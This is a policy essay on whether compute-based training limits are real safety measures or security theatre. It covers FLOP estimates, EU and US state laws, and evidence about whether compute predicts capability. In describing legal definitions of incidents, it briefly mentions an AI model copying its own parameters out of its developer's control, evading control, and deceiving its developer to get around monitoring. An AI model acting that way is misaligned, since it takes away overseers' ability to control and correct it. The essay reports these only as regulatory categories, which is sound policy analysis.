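# Limits on training large AI models: effective safety measure or security theatre?

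## What is a limit on training, and when would it be security theatre?

A training limit is a rule that imposes duties or prohibitions based on how much computation a developer uses to train an AI model. In October 2023, an executive order by US President Biden required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. President Trump has since revoked that order, but the European Union sets a similar threshold at 10^25 operations and California at 10^26. Some researchers want governments to ban the largest training runs. Supporters of limits hold that the amount of computation is the best early sign that a model could do serious harm. Critics think it is a poor sign and easy for developers to avoid, and some worry that the limits will reassure the public without protecting anyone.

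### What training consists of

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn input text into a prediction of the next piece of text. Training adjusts those numbers. It begins with pre-training, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved them. By the end of pre-training, the model has learned a great deal about language but, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains of Meta's own models, it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

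Post-training supplies that. Meta's engineers fine-tuned their models, continuing to train them on a smaller set of examples of good answers, and then trained them on human preferences between competing answers. Other developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Once people use the finished model, the computation goes into inference, which means running the model without changing its parameters. Training limits generally don't cover inference. A single answer takes far less compute than a training run, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, points out that inference for hundreds of millions of users can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training.

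The unit in all of this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP that go into training a model is its training compute. For language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

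Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. So

C = 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP,

which is the figure that Meta reports. The size of a model does not settle its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, applies the same formula to two models of 8 billion parameters each, one from Meta's Llama family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and gets 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for the first and 1.7 × 10^24 for the second, because Alibaba used more than twice as many tokens. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, N counts just the parameters active for that token.

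### What 10^26 FLOP means in hardware

Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In the main phase, each chip delivered about 400 trillion (4 × 10^14) useful FLOP per second, about two-fifths of its theoretical peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At that rate, 100,000 such chips would perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Meta's 16,384 chips would need about 177 days of uninterrupted running, and a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years.

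A limit on training compute is therefore a limit on total operations, and a developer with fewer chips can to some extent compensate by training for longer. Reporters and officials sometimes confuse this total with a speed. ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?*, published in 2024, described the US threshold as 10^26 operations per second rather than in total. A rule written that way would have applied to nobody, since a machine of that speed would need about 250 billion H100 chips.

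A less trivial ambiguity is which operations count towards the total. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest academic defence of such rules, would count only pre-training. They argue that the known statistical relation between compute and performance concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent (14 per cent in the largest ordinary case they knew of), and that other firms repeatedly fine-tune the same model, so somebody would have to keep re-measuring it. The European Union's AI Act counts everything up to release. The 1 per cent figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so the case for leaving out post-training is probably weaker now. Even in 2024, a small addition to the total could go with a large improvement in what the model could do. Heim and Koessler themselves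 report that enhancements after pre-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

### Thresholds, caps and controls on chips

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer may still train but has legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A training cap is an amount above which nobody may train at all, whatever the tests might have shown. Advocates of a cap generally want a treaty to impose it.

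Restrictions on chips differ from both because they govern who may buy, own or rent computing hardware, not any particular training run. The Biden order included a mild restriction of this kind. Heim and Koessler note that it required reports on computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second, even if their owners used them only to run finished models. Chip restrictions can also be used to enforce a cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system that would prevent dangerous training by cutting off access to the hardware it needs. But a government can control chip exports without setting a cap at home, or set a threshold at home without restricting who can buy chips.

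Much of the public debate has confused thresholds with caps. Neither the Biden order nor California's Senate Bill 1047 forbade anyone to train a model with 10^26 FLOP. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz, who opposed both, complained of limits on how much mathematics people may do, and ABC News quotes him asking about that figure: "what if that's the size of the model you need to, like, cure cancer?" His objection does not apply to either measure, since both allowed models of that size. Even a cap would not take away the systems that people already use. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that developers could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and today's chatbots would work exactly as before.

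### What Schneier meant by security theatre

The phrase "security theatre" comes from Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security. Barry Popik's *Security Theater* traces it to Schneier's book *Beyond Fear* (2003). Schneier has since given two slightly different definitions. *In Praise of Security Theater* (Schneier, 2007) defines it by purpose, as security "primarily designed to make you feel more secure". *Beyond Security Theater* (Schneier, 2009) defines it by effect, as measures that make people feel safer without improving their safety. His examples include guards who check photo identity cards in office lobbies, though nobody has explained what danger a valid card rules out, and the National Guard troops who stood in American airports with unloaded guns after the attacks of September 2001.

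For training limits, the definition by effect is more useful, because a legislator who sincerely wants to prevent a catastrophe may write a rule that prevents nothing, and a rule passed to calm voters may happen to work. Some critics concede that the intent was sincere. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told ABC News that the measure had emerged in "good faith" and was already starting to grow obsolete. The question is therefore whether training limits make people feel safer without making them much safer.

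Schneier thinks some security theatre is useful. His 2007 essay begins with a maternity ward that fits newborn babies with electronic ankle bracelets, which set off an alarm if someone carries a baby out. About 233 babies had been abducted in the United States in 22 years, against some 4 million births a year, which puts the risk at 1 in 375,000. Infant mortality at the time was 1 in 145. The bracelets provide very little protection, but mothers fear abduction far more than the risk warrants, and the bracelets are a cheap way to bring that fear into line with the risk. In his view, reassurance is valuable when people feel less safe than they are, but when they already feel safe enough, more of it leads them to neglect a real danger. He thinks politicians and companies mostly use theatre in the second way, as a substitute for the hard work of improving security.

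A training limit might reassure people, as the bracelets do. Many are worried, since 80,000 Hours reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. But the argument for the bracelets depends on knowing that the risk is only 1 in 375,000. Nobody has a comparable figure for the harm that a future AI model might do, so nobody can show that the public's fear exceeds the danger. The danger may also grow. *Bruce Schneier's New View on Security Theater*, an account of one of his talks, records an audience member's objection that if the real situation gets worse, people keep the good feeling the theatre gave them and underestimate the threat. That seems right, so reassurance isn't enough to justify a training limit, which also has to reduce the risk.

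### Who has made the charge

No prominent critic seems to have called training limits "security theatre", but several have said something close to it. The nearest official statement comes from California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a bill that would have required the developers of the largest models to adopt safeguards against catastrophe. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, wrote that the bill's focus on the most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and computation instead of the risks they pose.

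In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, used the language closest to "security theatre". She judged existing thresholds "likely to fail to mitigate risk" and warned that they could become "decorative" if governments set the number so high that it covers too few models, or define FLOP so loosely that developers can choose a counting method that favours them. Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that a threshold which regulators keep raising to track the largest models "does little to ensure safety", since smaller firms soon reach the same abilities with much less computation. He would still keep reporting requirements for the largest runs, to give policymakers "some peace of mind". This resembles Schneier's case for the ankle bracelets,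 except that the people reassured are officials rather than mothers.

Some critics make the charge against broader or different targets. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion article in the Free Beacon, claims that the AI safety movement's ideas "cannot meaningfully reduce" the risks. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises a rival policy that would require a company to persuade outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Westover expects this to result in "a sort of safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with a stamp of approval. So a government that stopped counting FLOP and judged each model on its merits, as Newsom preferred, would still be open to the charge.

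Defenders of thresholds reply that critics judge them against a purpose they were never meant to serve. Heim and Koessler agree that training compute is a crude proxy for risk. They want to use it only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination, and the results would determine which precautions a developer must take. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds as the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation, because they exempt small developers. These are reasonable answers, but they leave open whether thresholds improve safety. That depends on whether the filter catches the dangerous models and on what happens to the models it catches.

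### Three conditions

A training limit lowers risk only if all of the following hold:

1. The dangerous models lie above the line.
2. Developers cannot cheaply get the same result outside the limit's reach.
3. Crossing the line triggers something that makes harm less likely.

Schneier gives an example of each kind of failure. A country that spends billions guarding its railways has wasted the money if the bombers choose a shopping mall. Screening shoes at airports only makes the next bomber hide the explosive somewhere else. Soldiers with empty guns may be standing in the right place but cannot stop anyone.

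Whether a compute threshold covers the dangerous models depends on which danger the law is meant to address. Hooker observes that larger models produce more toxic text and are more likely to leak private data they have memorised, but that these problems already appear far below 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold set there misses many models that have them. Scott Wiener, the state senator who sponsored Senate Bill 1047, was concerned with critical harms. In a letter to Horowitz's investment firm, quoted by ABC News, he defended 10^26 as a clear way to exempt many models that, on current evidence, could not cause such harms. Evidence that a limit does little about toxic text therefore doesn't show that it would fail against critical harms such as cyberattacks.

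The two sides disagree about avoidance, which can be measured. Ball argues that a threshold gives AI developers one more reason to cut computation, an expense they already want to reduce. Banks, by contrast, want to grow, so a law that regulates them by size does not usually make them shrink. Heim and Koessler answer that a developer who uses less computation to stay under the threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker and therefore less dangerous model. Better methods, however, lower the amount of computation that a given ability requires. Heim and Koessler accept this, though they expect the change to be gradual. A regulator can adjust the threshold if the change is slow, but if it is fast, the second condition fails soon after the law takes effect. The condition would also fail if developers trained models in another country or on hardware that no regulator knows about.

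The third condition works differently for thresholds and for caps. Whether a threshold meets it depends on the duties it triggers and on who acts when a test goes badly. Ball doubts that the duties add much, because the largest companies already test their models extensively. Testing can also fail to change the outcome. According to 80,000 Hours, outside testers told OpenAI in 2026 that they could not tell whether its model Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A cap needs no test result, because the prohibition is itself the consequence, so whether it meets the condition depends on whether anyone can enforce it. But setting a cap too low does much more harm than setting a threshold too low, because it prevents whatever good the forbidden model would have done, while the threshold only gives a developer some paperwork and perhaps some delay. Horowitz's question about cancer is therefore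 a serious objection to a cap.

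## What do existing laws require above a compute threshold?

In the European Union and California, developers who train a model above the compute threshold must assess its risks, disclose certain facts about it and report serious incidents. New York and Illinois will add similar duties in 2027 and 2028. None of the laws that use a compute threshold limits how large a model anyone may train. The laws differ most in what a regulator can do when a developer neglects these duties or a report reveals a danger.

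| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 | More than 10^25 FLOP (a presumption that the developer can contest) | Notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
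| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
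| Illinois SB 315 | Training a "frontier model", on the Californian template, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, plus a yearly independent audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

### The European Union's presumption

The AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk", a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the Union's market or society. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, in the official text as of July 2026, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission designates it as equivalent. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can change this number as training methods and chips improve, but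 that text still has the original number.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the presumption works. They aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Before the main pre-training run begins, the developer should estimate how much compute the model will take. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, possibly long before training ends. The notice gives the estimate to two significant digits and describes how it was calculated, and the Commission tolerates an error of up to 30 per cent. A developer who expects to stay below the threshold has to keep tracking compute in case later training takes the total over it.

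Along with the notice, the developer may argue that this particular model carries no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. Evidence that the model falls short of the most advanced models of the day helps the developer's case, but safeguards don't, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model under good control still poses a risk that somebody must keep managing. The Commission expects the standard set by the most advanced models to rise, so a model of 2 × 10^25 FLOP might escape the class in 2028 although an identical one could not have in 2024. This partly answers the complaint that a fixed number goes out of date, but it requires a separate argument over each model.

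Developers of models in this class must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them. The Commission treats these duties as continuous from the start of pre-training until the model is no longer in use. Serious incidents include major security breaches, such as a model copying its own parameters out of the developer's control. Developers of open-weight models can claim an exemption from some of the Act's documentation rules unless their model counts as a systemic risk.

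The EU AI Act's method of counting compute leaves a gap. Developers must generally include all compute that adds to a model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. But in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, the compute used to train the stronger model does not count. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, Zach Harned pointed out that a company could train a large "teacher" above the threshold, keep it off the European market, and sell a smaller "student" that is nearly as capable but falls below the threshold. Harned doubted that this would work, because the Act also allows classification by capability. The student would escape the automatic trigger, but the Commission could still classify it if it noticed how capable the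 student was.

The Commission can demand information, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and have the model recalled from the market. Since 2 August 2026 it can also impose fines. Recall comes closest to a ban, but it only limits what a developer may sell in the EU, so the developer can still train models.

### The American state laws

California's Senate Bill 53, whose full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. The lower tier covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that many. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. With each new model, these developers must publish a short report covering details such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. They must report a critical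 safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. They may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report a serious danger.

In the upper tier, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how it tests models for catastrophic risk and what precautions it takes. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

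Each company decides what its framework promises. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must address, including computer security and the use of outside evaluators, but it doesn't set a maximum level of risk. A company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Breaking the current framework is a violation, for which the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trains above 10^26 FLOP has reporting duties but faces no fine under that clause for ignoring them.

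Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, they set a maximum penalty of $10 million, required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of their internal models, and counted some kinds of incident even when no harm resulted.

New York's law has a similar history. According to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but still let them train it. The legislature then replaced that version with the text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which follows California's law closely, often word for word. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and puts a new office within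 the Department of Financial Services in charge. Penalties, which again apply only to large developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026).

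Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's Senate Bill 315 as following the same template, with New York's scale of penalties, but adding an audit requirement that neither of the other states has. Each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the Act's framework requirements. A company with an undemanding framework could presumably pass such an audit while its model remained dangerous.

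State laws of this kind affect developers far beyond the states that pass them. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, which in practice means every major developer in the world. Legislators had this wider effect in mind. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a news report from May 2026, says that industry lobbyists had urged them to work towards a "de facto" national standard. The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5.

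### Federal measures

The Trump administration has withdrawn the federal compute thresholds that President Biden introduced. Harned recounts that the revoked Executive Order 14110 covered both models and any single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100 chips at peak speed. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May. It set requirements for "controlled models" trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, to help the United States and its allies stay ahead in AI. California's vetoed Senate Bill 1047 used the same 10^26 figure together with a training cost of $100 million. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, anyone who fine-tuned a covered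 model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model under the bill, subject to its own requirements. SB 53 has neither the cost test nor a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

In July 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would turn the state rules into federal law. The blogger thezvi listed its main parts in *AI #179 Part 2*, though he admitted he had not yet read the whole bill. It would require safety frameworks and reports on new models, incidents and internal use. It would also create an emergency power to shut models down and a licensing scheme for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. In exchange, it would permanently override the state laws and give enforcement to a single official in the Department of Commerce. Thezvi worries that if this official did not want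 to enforce the law, nobody else could. He also complained that the bill, like California's statute, sets no maximum level of catastrophic risk.

### Models that stay inside the company

A developer may use a new model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. As written, the American state laws deal with this better than EU law does.

Most of the AI Act's duties fall on companies that place a model on the EU market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach that market. The Commission's guidelines narrow this exclusion by treating internal use as placing a model on the market if the model runs processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. This would probably cover a model that decides customers'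 complaints but not one that helps researchers design its successor, although a lawyer could argue that the successor is a product and the model's work is essential to it.

If the developer releases the model, its duties cover the whole period since pre-training began, so a company that plans a release has reason to assess risks early. This doesn't help when a model causes harm during testing and is never released. Stijn Huijts, a lawyer at Geradin Partners, argues that incidents in controlled testing environments may therefore fall outside the Act altogether. Several of the best-known incidents of 2026, including the July attack on Hugging Face, began in tests.

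California counts any general-purpose model above the compute threshold as a frontier model, whether or not it is sold. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of using such a model internally, including the risk that it gets around human oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of those risks. New York has the same rule, except that a different schedule needs the state office's agreement. The Illinois bill also requires periodic reports on internal use, according to BillTrack50's summary.

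These summaries may be the most valuable thing the state laws produce, because governments otherwise have few ways to learn about models that only their developers can use. But the developers supply the summaries themselves, and California's statute gives the office that receives them no power to inspect the models. The EU can inspect models, but its law may not apply to those a developer keeps in-house.

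### How many models will cross the line

A fixed compute threshold catches more models every year as companies spend more on training. Kumar and Manning estimated how fast this will happen. They started with the world's total supply of AI compute, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year, and assumed that 30 to 40 per cent of it would go into training models for release. They divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90 per cent of training compute went into models within a factor of ten of the largest. They ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table below shows the median cumulative totals, with the range covering 90 per cent of the results in brackets.

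| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The median projection is that the number of models above the American threshold will grow more than elevenfold in three years. Kumar and Manning warn that such growth could strain regulators and burden companies whose models are no longer especially risky. They suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or exclude some models. One way to exclude models is the EU's procedure for contesting the presumption. Another would be to define the threshold relative to the largest model at the time. A rule covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the largest model's compute would catch a median of 14 to 16 new models each year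 from 2025 to 2028.

The totals are only a rough guide to how many models each law will cover. They include models sold only in China, which European and American rules would not cover, and leave out models that companies never release, some of which the state laws do cover. The underlying database also omits less prominent models, so the medians are probably too low. Kumar and Manning take confidence from their ranges containing the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the simulation to data from those years, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

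### What the duties have changed so far

The clearest effect is on the legal status of documents that the large companies were already producing. California's legislature acknowledged in the text of SB 53 that the major developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily, though it found their reporting inconsistent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) adds that a developer who already puts the required information in a system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, has complied. A framework or system card published in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law changed anyone's behaviour. But a promise in such a document now binds the company, so a developer that ignores its own framework risks a lawsuit from the state as well as embarrassment.

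Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well incident reporting works. California exempts the reports from its public records law. Its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized, aggregated summary each year, but the first is not due until 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later.

California's definition of an incident is also narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the thresholds are 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The only category that requires no harm is a model deceiving its own developer to get around monitoring, and this must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers but injured nobody might not count. A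 low number of incidents in the first summary would therefore be weak evidence that the models had behaved safely.

In California, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and according to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Illinois law does not give private citizens a right to sue either. A watchdog group that believes a company has broken its framework therefore has to persuade a state official to sue. Employees have more recourse under California's SB 53, which protects safety staff who tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger, and lets them recover their legal fees if they sue successfully over retaliation.

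It is too early to judge the EU regime fairly by its fines, because the Commission's main enforcement powers are only about two months old. For the first year after the duties took effect in August 2025, it could classify models but not take enforcement action. Even now it prefers to start with informal cooperation and escalate in stages, which is unlikely to lead to a fine within weeks. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

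### Whether the paperwork gives false assurance

The critics' case is strongest against the American laws. The developer writes the framework, carries out the assessment and summarises the result, and it may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. The penalties for breaking the rules are also small. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, California's $1 million penalty is less than half an hour's revenue, while the EU's 3 per cent would be $600 million. Some of the industry's behaviour also supports the critics. Anthropic supported SB 53, and lobbyists for AI companies asked Illinois to follow the Californian model, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected it to be a heavy burden.

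Confidentiality makes this worse. The public can read the frameworks and system cards, which companies write partly to show that they are careful. Incident reports and internal assessments, which are more likely to contain bad news, go to a government office and remain confidential. Someone who follows the published record could therefore feel safer while the confidential record was getting worse. This false reassurance could arise about the large models above the threshold, not just the small ones below it that worried Governor Newsom.

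Defenders of these laws reply that a government cannot act on dangers it does not know about. California's legislature justified mandatory reporting by saying that officials need timely warning when models acquire abilities that threaten the public. It also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions, including the 10^26 threshold. CNHI reported that advocates of the Illinois bill called it only a first step.

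The reply is sound up to a point, and the ban on false statements gives the documents more weight than a voluntary promise would. But it makes the value of reporting depend on what officials do next. Under SB 53, an official who reads an alarming report can pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government, but the statute gives nobody the power to stop the model's release. Unless another law applied, the legislature would have to pass a new one while the model was already in use. Under the European law, the same report could lead to a compulsory test and then a recall. The European law can therefore meet the condition that crossing the threshold leads to something that makes harm less likely, provided the Commission uses its powers. The American state laws meet it only to the extent that publicity, modest fines and whistleblower protections make companies more careful.

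## Is training compute a good way to pick out dangerous models?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to which general-purpose models are the most capable, but a poor guide to the dangers of specialised ones. Its weaknesses matter more than they did in 2024, because developers have since found ways to improve models with little extra training compute. Governments could instead test what each model can do, or regulate companies according to their size and spending. Tests measure danger more directly, but nobody can run them until a model exists, and company-based rules miss small developers.

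### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler connect compute to danger through three correlations. More training compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Models with lower loss tend to do better on useful tasks. More capable models can do more harm, since criminals can put them to worse uses and people rely on them for more important work. Each correlation is imperfect. On some tasks larger models did worse than smaller ones, though further scaling reversed this in some cases. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. These imperfections compound, so if each correlation were 0.8 and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

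They still prefer compute to any other first filter, for practical reasons. A developer can estimate the compute before a training run begins, so a government can require good computer security during training, when thieves might steal the model. The company that rents out the chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. And because compute costs money, a threshold spares developers who could not afford the compliance work. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million for 10^26. These figures assume a price they call optimistic and leave out staff and experiments.

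Regulators in other fields use similar thresholds to decide what to examine more closely, without treating a result above the threshold as proof of a problem. The US Environmental Protection Agency does a full ecological risk assessment only if a contaminant exceeds a set concentration. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

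If a compute threshold catches some harmless models, their developers only have to do some unnecessary reporting and testing. Missing a dangerous model is worse, because it might then go unexamined. The threshold's value therefore depends mostly on whether dangerous models fall below it, and in 2024 there was a respectable argument that they would not. Transformer acknowledged that small models sometimes beat larger ones, but pointed out that the best language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. It proposed testing every model above a threshold set somewhat higher than GPT-4's training compute, and raising the threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous.

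### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker doubted the connection between compute and performance from the start. Her main evidence is a list of small models that easily outperformed much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) beat Falcon 180B (180 billion), and Cohere's Aya 23 (8 billion) beat BLOOM (176 billion). She also tracked a public ranking of open-weight models, where the typical score of the best model with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to about 77 per cent over two years.

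These examples compare numbers of parameters, whereas the laws count operations. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so by the formula C = 6ND it took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The small Llama took about 7.2 × 10^23. Falcon had 22 times as many parameters as the small Llama but used only about five times as much compute. BLOOM seems an even weaker counterexample. Its developers trained it on only 366 billion tokens, or about 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so a count of compute would have ranked it below the small Llama despite its size.

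Hooker's examples show that a model can outperform one trained with five times as much compute. She gives several reasons. Removing duplicates and choosing better text lets a model learn the same things from less data. Fine-tuning teaches it to follow instructions using little compute, and distillation passes on some of a stronger model's abilities. Developers can also connect a model to search engines and other tools. All of these raise capability much more than they raise compute, and a new architecture could change the relationship between the two altogether, as the transformer did for language. But none of her small models overtook the best models of its day, and all of them are far below 10^25 FLOP, so they are weak evidence that a frontier model would fall below the threshold.

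### What GPT-5 changed

Better evidence came in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, the model just before it. GPT-5 still did better on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

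Post-training explains this. Until about September 2024, most developers used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then learned to use reinforcement learning to produce "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training from $200 million to $20 million. The estimate comes from limited data, and the size of the reduction varies with the test.

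OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but this would have taken more experiments, data and time than it could spare while competing with other companies. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's perspective.

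GPT-5 was part of a wider trend. Epoch AI reports that most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Some larger models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly outperform them. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so most of the best models of that period were probably above the European threshold of 10^25 but below the 10^26 that California later adopted.

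This counts against the higher threshold, but it fits Heim and Koessler's account of compute fairly well. A tenfold saving is within the five- to twentyfold range they gave for improvements after pre-training. They suggested that regulators might lower a threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for future improvements. They also predicted that such improvements would not let a model skip several generations, and a factor of ten is only about half a GPT generation, if each generation multiplies compute by 100. The European threshold happens to be a tenth of the American one, so it has roughly the margin they suggested.

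The old pattern of newer models using more training compute may also return. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, developers can increase the compute for reasoning training tenfold every four months. If it started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training in eight months, and further increases would then noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and a reliable estimate of its training compute would test that forecast. If post-training comes to use as much compute as pre-training, a rule that counts only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler wanted, would leave out half the total.

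### The wider statistical record

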